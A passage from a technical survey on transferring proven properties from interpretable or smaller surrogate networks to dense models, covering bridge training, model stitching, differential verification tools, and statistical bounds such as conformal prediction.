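The margin rule needs $\varepsilon$, the largest difference between the two models' scores anywhere on the domain. Gao and colleagues prove no bound on $\varepsilon$, and their losses are averages over training text. The bridge losses also concern hybrid runs, whereas $\varepsilon$ compares the two models running alone. The hybrid run closest to that comparison switches from the dense model to the sparse one before the first sublayer. It runs the whole sparse model, but on token embeddings translated from the dense model.

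For properties of the output, a surrogate helps only when the domain is too large to run the dense model on every prompt. On a short list of prompts, one could measure the gap between the two models, but one could also check directly whether the dense model's outputs have the property. When the domain is too large for that, the bound on $\varepsilon$ has to come from a proof or from a sample.

Bridge training helps with a layer-by-layer proof because it reduces the mismatches that the proof has to bound. But Gao and colleagues' architecture creates a new difficulty because AbsTopK is discontinuous. If it keeps one value out of two, it turns (1.00, 0.99) into (1.00, 0) and (1.00, 1.01) into (0, 1.01), so an input change of 0.02 changes the output by about 1.4. The ratio of output change to input change grows without limit as the inputs get closer to the tie, so neither the encoders nor the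 sparse model's own layers have a finite Lipschitz constant. Without a finite $L$, the recurrence $e_{i+1} \le L\,e_i + \delta$ gives no bound.

A proof could get around this in at least two ways. It could show that the same values stay in the top $k$ for all activations that can occur on the domain, or it could add the largest possible jump to $\delta$. The second option increases $\delta$ only slightly if the values near the cut-off are close to zero.

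### How expressive a bridge may be

Gao and colleagues' bridges are nearly linear, and the evidence from them depends on this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network corresponds to almost any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated.

A common way to test whether a network implements a given algorithm is to swap parts of its activations between inputs. An alignment map specifies which part of the activations is supposed to hold each of the algorithm's intermediate values. The tester runs the network on one input, replaces the part matched to one value with that part's activations from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct predictions.

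Under the theorem's assumptions, for any algorithm and any network there is an alignment map under which the network passes this test perfectly. The assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that the activations at every layer still identify the input, and that at every layer each possible output results from some setting of the activations. The network must also be assumed to have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order and to solve the task. Roughly, a powerful enough map can read the input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do, and write in activations that produce that answer, so the tester attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

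The theorem only proves that such a map exists, and the map could be an extreme case of overfitting. But Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and tested them on new examples. One task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, a 410-million-parameter Pythia language model reached near-perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of training, and even before training, when its weights were random. The model itself started to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy improved roughly as the model's own performance did.

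This is a good reason to keep a bridge simple, but a simple bridge can miss a real correspondence. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while nonlinear maps were nearly perfect at every layer. Either the third layer stores the information in a nonlinear form, or the nonlinear maps supplied it themselves. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

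How much the bridge's expressiveness matters depends on the guarantee. The margin rule for outputs compares only the two models' scores, so a proven bound on $\varepsilon$ is valid whichever bridge the proof uses, though a more expressive bridge may be harder to bound. The meaning of a claim about the dense model's internals, however, depends on the bridge. If the bridge is expressive enough, "the dense model represents the quote type here" may be true only of the dense model and the bridge together.

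Training can also produce this problem. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) studies maps from one layer's sparse features to the next layer's in the same model. An unconstrained map failed to align the features or preserve the information that the output depended on, even though it linked each feature strongly to a few others, which looked like meaningful structure. The paper's remedy is to use the map to estimate the next layer's dense activations, then convert that estimate into sparse features with that layer's own fixed encoder. Gao and colleagues' sparse-to-dense loss has a similar effect because the dense layers must be able to continue from the decoder's output.

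### Stitching models that already exist

Gao and colleagues can use a simple bridge partly because the sparse model adapts to it during training. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of translation between models that were already trained and could not adapt. Each pair consisted of a smaller and a larger dense model from the same family. They translated between the models' residual streams with affine maps (a linear map plus a constant). Training minimised the squared error of the translation in each direction, and the error after translating activations to the other model and back. It did not use the models' outputs, because that would have taken much more computing power.

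The table gives the average loss in nats per token on web text. In the stitched runs, the first part of one model passes its translated activations to the last part of the other.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller | Larger, after a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
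| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

The GPT-2 models stitch together best, but starting in the smaller model and finishing in the larger one still gives a loss 0.31 nats above the larger model's own. A difference in loss is not the same as a KL divergence between the models. For a sense of scale, though, if the divergence were 0.31 nats, Pinsker's inequality would guarantee preserving only choices with a probability lead of more than 0.79.

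The Pythia results show why squared error is a poor guide to how well one model can use another's activations. Translating the 160M model's activations into the 70M model's space and back raised the 160M model's loss by only 0.15, so the translation preserved most of the information. Yet the 70M model did much worse with the translated activations than with its own, with a loss of 4.21 compared with 3.60. The hybrid losses in bridge training penalise this failure.

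Individual features transferred unevenly. Chen and colleagues took directions that make one Gemma model answer in a given language and translated them into the other model. The translated directions worked on average, but for individual languages they mostly either worked about as well as the model's own directions or hardly worked at all. More common languages tended to transfer better. Features that track sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those for particular meanings tended to transfer either well or badly. An average over features or languages would hide the ones that failed, and a guarantee might depend on one of those.

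Width also limits a linear map. If the surrogate's residual stream is narrower than the dense model's, translated directions can span only part of the dense model's activation space, and the surrogate can't be used to detect anything stored outside that part. Weight-sparse models avoid this if they are at least as wide as the dense model.

A simpler approach is to match the two models' components by position instead of learning a map between them. Sheng and Fu (2026) tested this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using transformers of about 416 million parameters that predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared the circuits of a dense version with those of a version in which 75 percent of the weights were zero. Measured by groups of connections, the circuits hardly overlapped, sometimes little more than random ones would. The overlap was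 much higher for the ten most important attention heads, but it fell sharply once they broke ties between equally important heads at random.

Starting from the dense model's own weights doesn't guarantee a match either. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), further training made GPT-2's attention sparse, and the resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40 to 50 percent. The paper treats this as expected, because the method is meant to reorganise the computation, but it is a reason for caution when using the sparse version as evidence about the original.

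### Bridge losses in larger models

Gao and colleagues demonstrated steering on one small dense model, and they still describe their results on existing dense models as preliminary in the abstract of their 2026 conference version. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since used Gao and colleagues' bridge losses at a much larger scale, for a different kind of surrogate. They studied what changes inside a language model when further training teaches it to reason at length before it answers. They worked with pairs of models from before and after this training, at sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

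Their surrogate combines the reasoning model's attention layers with the earlier model's MLPs. An adapter, a small network with few active features, runs beside each MLP and learns to reproduce the effect of whatever reasoning training changed in that MLP. The surrogate and the reasoning model have the same kind of residual stream, so activations can pass between them without an encoder or decoder. As in Gao and colleagues' method, training includes a loss on hybrid runs that switch once from one model to the other, in either direction.

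Hu and colleagues then tested mixtures of surrogate and original layers, including some mixtures not used in training. They replaced the first few layers of the reasoning model, the last few, or a single one. The output always diverged less from the original than when they replaced every layer. If the surrogate's later layers had been correcting mistakes made by its earlier ones, replacing a single layer could have caused more divergence than replacing them all. This is encouraging for layer-by-layer proofs, although the result is again about averages.

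In the 7-billion-parameter pair, the surrogate's most likely next token still differed from the reasoning model's at 9.2 to 13.6 percent of positions, depending on how many features could be active. Much of this difference probably comes from the training data, which was not the data used to produce the reasoning model. Fully retraining the MLPs on the same data also left an error of 8.5 percent. Even at the lowest rate, the surrogate differs on about one token in eleven, which is far from Top-1 equivalence, so a proof about its token choices would not carry over to the reasoning model without a margin.

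Hu and colleagues also applied an intervention from the surrogate to the original reasoning model. They traced the surrogate's use of words like "wait" to about 2.5 percent of the adapter features. Removing these features shortened the surrogate's answers by more than half without reducing its accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the original also shortened its answers, but slightly reduced its accuracy. The surrogate as a whole would be no easier to verify than the original, since it still contains the earlier model's dense MLPs.

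In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) translate only scores for how important each attention head and MLP is to a task, which is much less than a bridge translates. They use a learned matrix to predict a larger model's scores from a small model's. They measured the predicted circuits by how much of the larger model's performance they recover, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The average was 0.44 for transfer from Llama 3's 1-billion-parameter model to its 3-billion-parameter one, on tasks left out of the matrix's training, compared with 0.25 for random matrices and 0.38 for direct analysis of the larger model. Results were weaker for pairs further apart in size and much weaker for Qwen 2.5 models.

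The controls show that the learned map itself contributes to the score. When Shao and colleagues scrambled the small model's scores before translating them, they still got 0.40 on one set of science questions, compared with 0.54 for the best unscrambled version. On most of the other tasks, scrambling brought the score close to the random level. Even a perfect result would show only which parts of the larger model matter, not what they compute.

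### Computing costs and narrow surrogates

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than comparable dense models. Much of this overhead arises because graphics processors multiply matrices in solid blocks, while a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered through its matrices. On Nvidia's widely used H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the others together perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better training methods to recover some of the lost efficiency, for instance by leaving fewer neurons inactive. But they argue that even chips designed for scattered weights could not match the efficiency of dense multiplication, because any weight might have to connect to any part of the chip.

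The compute needed to run the surrogate matters less if only the dense model is deployed. The surrogate still has to be trained, which is impractical if it must match a leading model on all the text that model can handle. So far, Gao and colleagues have also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They say their main hope is to eventually train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and use it to learn what to look for in larger ones. Such a model could suggest many hypotheses about a deployed system, but the margin rule would not transfer its properties to that system.

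They also propose training a sparse model, with bridges to a leading model, on only a narrow set of safety-related tasks, such as those involving deception, refusal or pursuing goals. This is closer to a guarantee than their other proposal. They suggest it could support safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

A narrower domain makes the margin rule easier to apply, because $\varepsilon$ has to be small on fewer inputs and the surrogate can use all its capacity on them. But the domain needs a definition precise enough for a proof or a sampling procedure. Such a definition is easy to write for Python strings awaiting a closing quote but much harder for deception, since any collection of training examples will leave out some situations in which a model might deceive someone. The surrogate would not have been trained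 to match the dense model in those situations, and a bound established on the collected examples would not apply to them.

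## Bounding the difference between two networks by proof

Verification tools can prove the bound on $\varepsilon$ that the margin rule needs, at least for pairs of small networks. Their success depends largely on how closely the two networks' individual weights match.

### Encoding both networks as one problem

The direct method is to join the networks together. Both receive the same unknown input $x$, an extra layer subtracts one network's scores from the other's, and a solver looks for the largest result:

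$$\varepsilon^* = \max_{x \in D}\ \max_j\ |f_j(x) - g_j(x)|.$$

Bounding the difference between two ReLU networks is a mixed-integer programming problem, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each neuron has one such variable, which indicates whether its input is positive. For any setting of these variables, both networks are linear and the problem is easy to solve. But a pair of networks with 300 neurons each has 600 of these variables, so there are up to $2^{600}$ settings.

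The margin rule works with any upper bound on the exact maximum $\varepsilon^*$, so the solver can work on an easier, relaxed version of the problem, as long as the resulting bound is not too large. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis used a relaxation to compare neural networks with the equations of an electricity grid. They let the 0-or-1 variables take values in between, which gave a very loose bound, and then added constraints in stages to tighten it. On test grids of 14 to 200 nodes, their bounds were often far tighter than those from a leading commercial solver working on the original problem.

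General-purpose verifiers do badly on joined networks, even when the two networks are identical. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) joined a network to a copy of itself, so the true difference was zero everywhere. One leading verifier ran for several hours without proving that the difference was small, and another could not have proved it in any amount of time. Both tools work with ranges for each neuron, and after a few layers those ranges no longer reflect that matching neurons in the two copies always have equal values.

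### Tracking the difference itself

ReluDiff introduced differential verification, which proved the same result in less than a second. It pairs each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other and computes a range for the difference between them, as well as the usual range for each neuron.

Suppose one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2.1x)$ and its partner computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Their outputs range from 0 to 2.1 and from 0 to 2. Subtracting these ranges gives a difference between −2 and 2.1, as if one neuron could be at its maximum while the other is at zero. Differential verification starts from the difference between the two ReLU inputs, which is $0.1x$ and so lies between −0.1 and 0.1. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the difference between the outputs also lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a range about 20 times narrower than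 the one from subtraction.

The same idea works layer by layer. Let $h$ and $s$ be the activations that enter a layer in the two networks, and let $\Delta = h - s$. If the layer has weights $W_f$ and $W_g$ and constants $b_f$ and $b_g$, the difference after multiplying by the weights is

$$W_f\,\Delta + (W_f - W_g)\,s + (b_f - b_g).$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the others add the difference introduced in this layer. The recurrence $e_{i+1} \le L\,e_i + \delta$ has the same structure, but it reduces each layer to two worst-case numbers. A differential verifier tracks the signed difference at each neuron separately, so differences in opposite directions can cancel.

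The ReLU step depends on whether each neuron's input in the pair is always, never, or sometimes positive on the domain, which gives nine combinations. Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, handles six of them without further approximation. If both inputs are always positive, for instance, the difference passes through unchanged. The other three require an approximation, and the resulting errors accumulate with depth. When the final range is too wide, the verifier splits the domain and repeats the analysis on each part.

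*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) improved on ReluDiff's approximations. Where ReluDiff replaces a formula for the difference with fixed numbers, NeuroDiff often keeps a formula that later layers can still simplify. The paper gives an example that compares a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Subtracting the ranges computed separately for each network put the output difference between −21.83 and 21.12. ReluDiff narrowed this to between −3.11 and 2.56, and NeuroDiff to between −1.65 and 1.18.

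ReluDiff's main tests compared 49 networks with copies whose weights had 16 bits instead of 32. It proved 745 of 842 claims, while the two general-purpose verifiers it was compared with each proved at most 413. The largest network was a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. When every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 grey levels, ReluDiff succeeded on 22 of 100 images for this network within the limit of 30 minutes per image. NeuroDiff handled changes of up to 6 levels. In a different test, 21 pixels of each image could take any value. NeuroDiff proved all 100 claims in about 1,000 seconds in total, while an upgraded ReluDiff proved 30 in about 145,000 seconds.

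However, most of these results are not enough for the margin rule. Both tools limit the change in only one score, normally that of the predicted class, so a rival's score could still rise by any amount. The target limit for the digit classifiers was also fairly loose, at 1 on scores that typically run from −10 to 10. Even if it covered all the scores, the rule would require a lead of more than 2. Rounding is another problem. Teuber and colleagues point out that there is no complete argument that the existing equivalence tools' proofs hold for networks running in floating-point arithmetic, so they left the 16-bit copies out of their tests.

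### What kind of equivalence to prove

Let $g$ be the network that already has a proof and $f$ the one that needs it. The two are ε-equivalent if their scores differ by less than $\varepsilon$, and Top-1 equivalent if they always make the same choice. Teuber and colleagues also define δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires $f$ and $g$ to make the same choice only on those inputs in $D$ where $g$'s top answer has a probability of at least $\delta$, with $\delta$ between 0.5 and 1.

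They proposed it because the other two relations seldom hold on large domains. Pruning a network nearly always changes its choice on some inputs where its top two probabilities were close. In their work $g$ is the original network and $f$ a pruned version, whereas here $g$ is the surrogate and $f$ the dense model. If the surrogate provably chooses $y$ with probability at least $\delta$ throughout $D$, and the dense model is δ-Top-1 equivalent to the surrogate on $D$, then the dense model also chooses $y$ throughout $D$.

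A confidence threshold implies a minimum margin. If the top answer has probability at least $\delta$, every other answer has at most $1-\delta$, so the lead in scores is at least $\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$. This bound is about 2.2 for a threshold of 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. Two networks whose scores never differ by more than 1 are therefore 0.9-Top-1 equivalent by the margin rule.

Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without difference tracking to measure how much it helps. The time limit was two minutes per claim for the first two relations and ten minutes for δ-Top-1 equivalence. The neuron counts are for hidden layers.

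| Relation | Networks, each compared with a pruned copy | Claims tested | Proved with tracking | Proved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), 300 neurons | 306 | 150 | 149 |
| ε-equivalence | Digit classifier, 200 neurons | 701 | 352 | 23 |
| Top-1 | Digit classifiers, 200 and 1,024 neurons | 1,199 | 885 | 895 |
| δ-Top-1 | Particle classifiers, 40 to 160 neurons, retrained after pruning | 1,600 | 77 | 73 |
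| δ-Top-1 | Rice-variety classifiers, 40 to 160 neurons | 640 | 236 | 200 |

Tracking helped most with ε-equivalence of the digit classifier, which has 784 inputs. It hardly changed the number of proofs for ACAS Xu, where splitting the domain is often enough because there are only five inputs. It was a slight hindrance for Top-1 equivalence because it took extra time and gave no useful information.

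Teuber and colleagues argue that this is true of differential verification in general. Suppose a verifier shows that the lead of one answer over another differs by at most 0.3 between the two networks. Top-1 equivalence must hold even on inputs where $g$'s lead is barely above zero. On those inputs $f$'s lead could be as low as −0.3, so the bound doesn't prove that $f$ gives the same answer. If $g$ has a confidence of at least 0.9, its lead is at least 2.2, so $f$'s lead is at least 1.9 and the two networks agree.

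For δ-Top-1 equivalence, the gain from tracking is clearer in speed than in the number of proofs. With tracking, VeryDiff proved 0.9-Top-1 equivalence for one small particle classifier in 300 seconds. Without it, VeryDiff had covered only 19 percent of the domain after ten minutes. Of the particle claims, VeryDiff proved 77 with tracking and 73 without, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, proved 18. Most of VeryDiff's advantage on these claims must therefore come from something else in its design. For the digit classifier, VeryDiff needed tracking to beat α,β-CROWN, which proved 175 claims, more than VeryDiff proved without it.

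VeryDiff found inputs that violated 1,427 of the 1,600 particle claims. These claims were false partly because heavy pruning had ruined the accuracy of some networks.

### Reusing a proof on a near-copy

A proof about one network can also speed up a proof about another, even without a bound on the difference between them. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) does this with a tool called IVAN. Many complete verifiers split a problem into cases, for example according to whether a neuron's input is positive, and keep splitting until they can prove every case. The splits form a tree. To verify an updated network, IVAN removes the splits that contributed little from the old tree and starts from what remains. It then proves each remaining case afresh on the new network, so the result is as reliable as an ordinary proof.

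On image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons whose weights had been rounded to 8 or 16 bits, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. With random changes of 2 percent to every weight, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but with changes of 10 percent it was slower than verifying from scratch on four of the five networks. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) also found that reusing parts of proofs indiscriminately can slow verification.

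Ugare and colleagues prove that when only the last layer changes, the old tree is certain to work if the weights change little enough. The largest change allowed is proportional to the margin that the old proof established and inversely proportional to the size of the activations entering the layer.

This method would be of little use for most sparse surrogates. When the tree splits on neurons, each split refers to a specific neuron, so the two networks need the same architecture and similar weights.

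### Why not verify the dense model directly?

A surrogate was meant to avoid the need to analyse the dense model, but all these methods analyse it anyway. If a verifier can bound $f - g$ over the whole domain, it might seem simpler to verify $f$ directly.

In general this objection is correct. If the network $g$ always outputs zero, bounding $f - g$ is the same task as bounding $f$, so no method can make every difference easy to bound. Complexity results also support the objection. Proving ε-equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, as is proving a property of one network, and Teuber and colleagues showed that proving Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete too.

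Some differences are much easier to bound than either network. In the extreme case, the difference between two identical copies is zero, however complicated the network is. For a pruned copy, the formula for $\delta$ from Li, Liu and colleagues requires no analysis of the dense model beyond a limit on its activations, and a rough limit can be enough. Suppose the deleted weights have a norm of 0.001 and the true maximum activation is 10. Using a limit of 100 instead raises the bound on the layer's error from 0.01 to only 0.1. The same tenfold overestimate could easily make a direct proof about $f$ fail.

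A single limit can also be used for many properties, because once $\varepsilon$ is known for a domain, each further property on that domain only has to be verified on the surrogate. Suppose it takes 10 hours to bound the difference, 2 hours to verify a property of the dense model and half an hour to verify it on the surrogate. The indirect method then takes less total time if there are seven or more properties. This saving requires the properties to share a domain. The digit-classifier proofs each cover small changes to one image, so a new image needs a new limit. Reuse is easier for ACAS Xu because each of its domains covers a range of flight situations.

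So the reply holds when the surrogate is a near-copy, when there are several properties to prove on one domain, and when the surrogate satisfies them by more than the margin rule requires. However, the more closely $g$ resembles $f$, the easier it is to bound the difference, but the less there is to gain from studying $g$ instead. For example, a 16-bit copy of a dense network is no easier to interpret than the 32-bit original. Pruning is the most promising compromise, since it can remove enough weights to simplify the analysis while leaving the others in place.

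### Neurons without partners

Pruned and quantised (rounded) copies suit differential verification because every neuron has an obvious counterpart and $W_f - W_g$ is small. *QEBVerif* (2022) describes a sound and complete method for quantised networks. Pruning whole neurons leaves the two networks with different widths, but this is easy to fix. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) puts a dummy neuron with the value zero in each empty position, although the guarantee it then computes is probabilistic. The match between neurons can also survive retraining after pruning. Teuber and colleagues pruned 21 or 51 percent of the weights in digit classifiers and trained them further, and VeryDiff still proved 484 claims of ε-equivalence with difference tracking, compared with 106 without.

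A sparse model trained separately has no such partners. Even when two networks compute exactly the same function, a differential verifier can give a loose bound on their difference if it pairs their neurons wrongly. Suppose one network has hidden neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and outputs the first minus the second, which equals $x$. The other has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with its output weights swapped to match. For $x$ between −1 and 1, subtracting the separate output ranges bounds the difference between −2 and 2. Pairing the neurons by position and using plain intervals gives a wider range, −4 to 4. The correct pairing gives exactly zero.

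Reordering the neurons solves this example but not the general problem. A weight-sparse model may use many neurons to compute what a single neuron computes in the dense model, or have neurons with no clear counterpart there. Padding the narrower network with zeros doesn't fix this mismatch, because it only makes the matrices the same size.

Bridges could in principle supply the missing pairing, but no one appears to have used a learned map in this way in a proof. Suppose a linear map $P$ translates the surrogate's activations into the dense model's at one layer, and $P'$ does so at the next. With $\Delta = h - Ps$, the weight mismatch $W_f - W_g$ in the earlier formula becomes

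$$W_f P - P' W_g.$$

Training could make this small even for models of different widths, but the nonlinear step that follows is a problem. Suppose $P'$ predicts one dense neuron's input by adding the inputs of two sparse neurons, which are 1 and −1. If the prediction is exact, the dense neuron's input is 0, so its output after a ReLU is also 0. But the sparse neurons output 1 and 0, which add up to 1. A linear map that matches the models before a ReLU can therefore fail after it, unless it pairs neurons one to one.

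Gao and colleagues' bridges avoid part of this problem because they connect the residual streams rather than individual neurons. A verifier would then have to bound the mismatch of a whole attention or MLP sublayer at once, for example with a joint encoding. That would be a smaller problem than encoding both models in full, but the verifier could no longer cancel differences neuron by neuron.

### The largest networks so far

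Some 2026 work applies difference tracking to two runs of one network, pairing each neuron with itself, to prove that similar inputs always give similar outputs. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) handled networks with up to 500 neurons in a layer, or six layers of 50. The previous best method had reached 15 neurons. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split problems by which run gives a neuron the higher value, rather than by whether the neuron's input is positive in one run. They tested this on 817 problems, including some on classifiers of small colour photographs and traffic signs.

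In 2020, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff analysed pairs of networks with different weights, including a digit classifier with 4,096 hidden neurons that is still among the largest networks analysed this way. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 MLP neurons, plus attention layers. No differential verifier appears to have handled two transformers with different weights.

Verifying even a single transformer is "at a very early stage", according to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). The main obstacle is attention, which multiplies activations by each other as well as by fixed weights. In a differential proof, a difference in the queries would therefore interact with differences in the keys and values.

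Theoretical results suggest that exact comparison is even harder for transformers than for ReLU networks. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies idealised transformers whose attention heads each attend to exactly one position. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with their size. For a class of transformers with limited numerical precision, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) constructs a logical formula that is true of a text exactly when a student and its teacher give different outputs anywhere in it. Proving that the formula is never true would establish exact agreement, but a surrogate that only approximates its teacher would fail this test.

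Equivalence checking extends to large language models when the weights are the same. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of a model in different software frameworks. It also describes an earlier tool, TrainVerify, designed to check that spreading a frontier-scale model's training over many processors leaves the computation unchanged. These methods show that two sequences of operations perform the same calculation, so they don't apply to a surrogate that performs a different one.

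For language models with compressed weights, developers rely on benchmark scores instead. These scores can hide large differences, even between near-copies. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared two 4-bit versions of the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but in 17.66 percent of cases one version was right and the other wrong.

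## Bounding the difference by sampling

One can bound the difference between two models statistically by running both on a random sample of inputs and measuring how much their outputs differ. Some inputs may exceed this bound, but the size of the networks affects only the compute needed to run them, so the method works for models far too large for any verifier.

### A sample with no failures

Suppose the surrogate and the dense model disagree on a fraction $p$ of inputs. The probability that $n$ independent draws include no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

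$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After $n$ agreements in a row, one can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the disagreement rate is below about $3/n$. A million clean samples give a limit of 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 disagreements in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion clean samples.

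Disagreement can be defined to suit the margin rule. In the quote task, a prompt could count as a disagreement if the gap between the two quote marks' scores differs between the models by at least the surrogate's certified lead. If a million random prompts contain no disagreements, then with 95 percent confidence, the dense model ranks the marks correctly on all but about 3 in a million prompts from the same distribution.

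If a single property is easy to check on each output, the case for testing the dense model directly is as strong here as it was for proofs. If the dense model ranked the marks correctly on the same prompts, the limit would be the same $3/n$ and would require no surrogate or proof.

A single bound on the gap can again serve many properties, but with sampling this saves little, since testing 100 properties directly on one clean sample gives a bound of about $7.6/n$ for all of them together. A surrogate is more useful when the large model is expensive to run and the gap between the models is small and steady. A few runs can then bound the gap, even if they are too few to learn much about the large model's behaviour directly.

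### Conformal prediction

The zero-failure bound needs a threshold for "too far apart" before sampling starts. Conformal prediction takes the threshold from the sample instead. It sorts the errors from $n$ calibration runs and, for a chosen failure rate $\alpha$, uses the error with rank

$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 runs and a failure rate of 5 percent, $61 \times 0.95 = 57.95$, so the bound is the 58th smallest error.

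If the next run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the ranking. The error therefore falls within the bound with a probability of at least 58/61, or 95.1 percent. This requires no assumption about how either model works or how the errors are distributed. However, a 5 percent failure rate requires at least 19 runs. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of runs, and the bound is infinite.

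The 95 percent is an average over calibration samples as well as new inputs, so the coverage from any one sample may be lower. For 60 runs, there is a 42 percent chance that the 58th smallest error covers less than 95 percent of new runs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by stating both a coverage level and the confidence that the bound reaches it. It uses the second-largest of 8,000 errors, which covers at least 99.9 percent of new draws with 99.7 percent confidence. The zero-failure bound has the same form but uses the largest error, which for 60 runs covers at least 95 percent of new runs with 95 percent confidence.

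### A worked case with camera-based controllers

The fullest attempt to transfer a guarantee this way comes from robotics. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) studies controllers that move a simulated machine based on a 64-by-64-pixel image and a velocity. Existing tools cannot verify such a controller because its input has thousands of dimensions and nobody has a usable formula for how the machine's state determines the image.

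Geng and colleagues' surrogates are small networks with two layers of 20 neurons, which take the machine's exact physical state as input instead of the image. The networks are not weight-sparse, but the transfer problem is the same. To collect training data, the team ran the image-based controller and recorded its actions together with the true states.

Training aims both to imitate the large controller's actions and to keep the small controller's Lipschitz constant low. A network with a smaller Lipschitz constant is typically quicker to verify and less sensitive to noise, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Cocktail*. (In their method, the distilled student replaces its teachers as the deployed controller, so no guarantee has to transfer.) When one change to the weights can serve both aims, Geng and colleagues follow a direction midway between the two gradients. When the aims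 conflict, they prioritize imitation but remove the part of the step that would raise the Lipschitz constant.

The next step is reachability analysis. Starting from a region of initial states, a tool computes a set for each time step that is guaranteed to contain every state the machine could be in at that step under the small controller. The machine counts as safe here if the last set lies entirely inside a goal region. For the inverted pendulum, the goal is a rod angle between 0 and 0.35 radians after 30 steps.

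To extend this result to the image-based controller, Geng and colleagues bound the gap between the two controllers in one of two ways. The trajectory method runs both controllers from the same starting state and records the largest distance between the two machines' states at any step. The action method records the largest difference between the controllers' commands. In each region of starting states, they measure this gap from 60 random starting states and use the 58th smallest value as the bound.

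The trajectory method applies the margin rule for unsafe sets at each time step, enlarging every reachable set by the method's bound. The action method widens the range of possible commands and recomputes the reachable sets. This adds uncertainty at every step, so the sets can grow quickly.

If the gap is too large in some region, the procedure splits the region and trains a closer imitation for each part. If the gap is acceptable but the sets still extend outside the goal, it trains a controller with a lower Lipschitz constant, which may widen the gap again. The final systems used four small controllers for the pendulum, four for balancing a pole on a cart and ten for driving an underpowered car up a hill.

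Geng and colleagues compared these methods with a baseline that applies conformal prediction to the image-based controller alone, using the same data and regions. They divided the starting states into small cells and counted a cell as truly safe if all ten simulated runs from it reached the goal. The table gives the percentage of truly safe cells that each method verified.

| Task | Statistics alone | Trajectory gap, one small controller | Trajectory gap, several | Action gap, one small controller | Action gap, several |
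|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 65.6 | 46.6 | 79.4 | 6.0 | 40.5 |
| Mountain car | 46.9 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 10.5 | 26.6 |
| Cart and pole | 67.0 | 72.3 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 72.4 |

The trajectory method with several controllers verified more than statistics alone on all three tasks. This is the best evidence that a surrogate can improve on sampling, although a poor surrogate can also do worse than sampling alone, as the single controller did for the pendulum. The method probably gained because the trajectory gaps were tiny. Enlarging the reachable sets by these gaps made no visible difference in a plot, so 60 runs were enough to bound the gap across a whole region, while reachability analysis supplied the detail within it.

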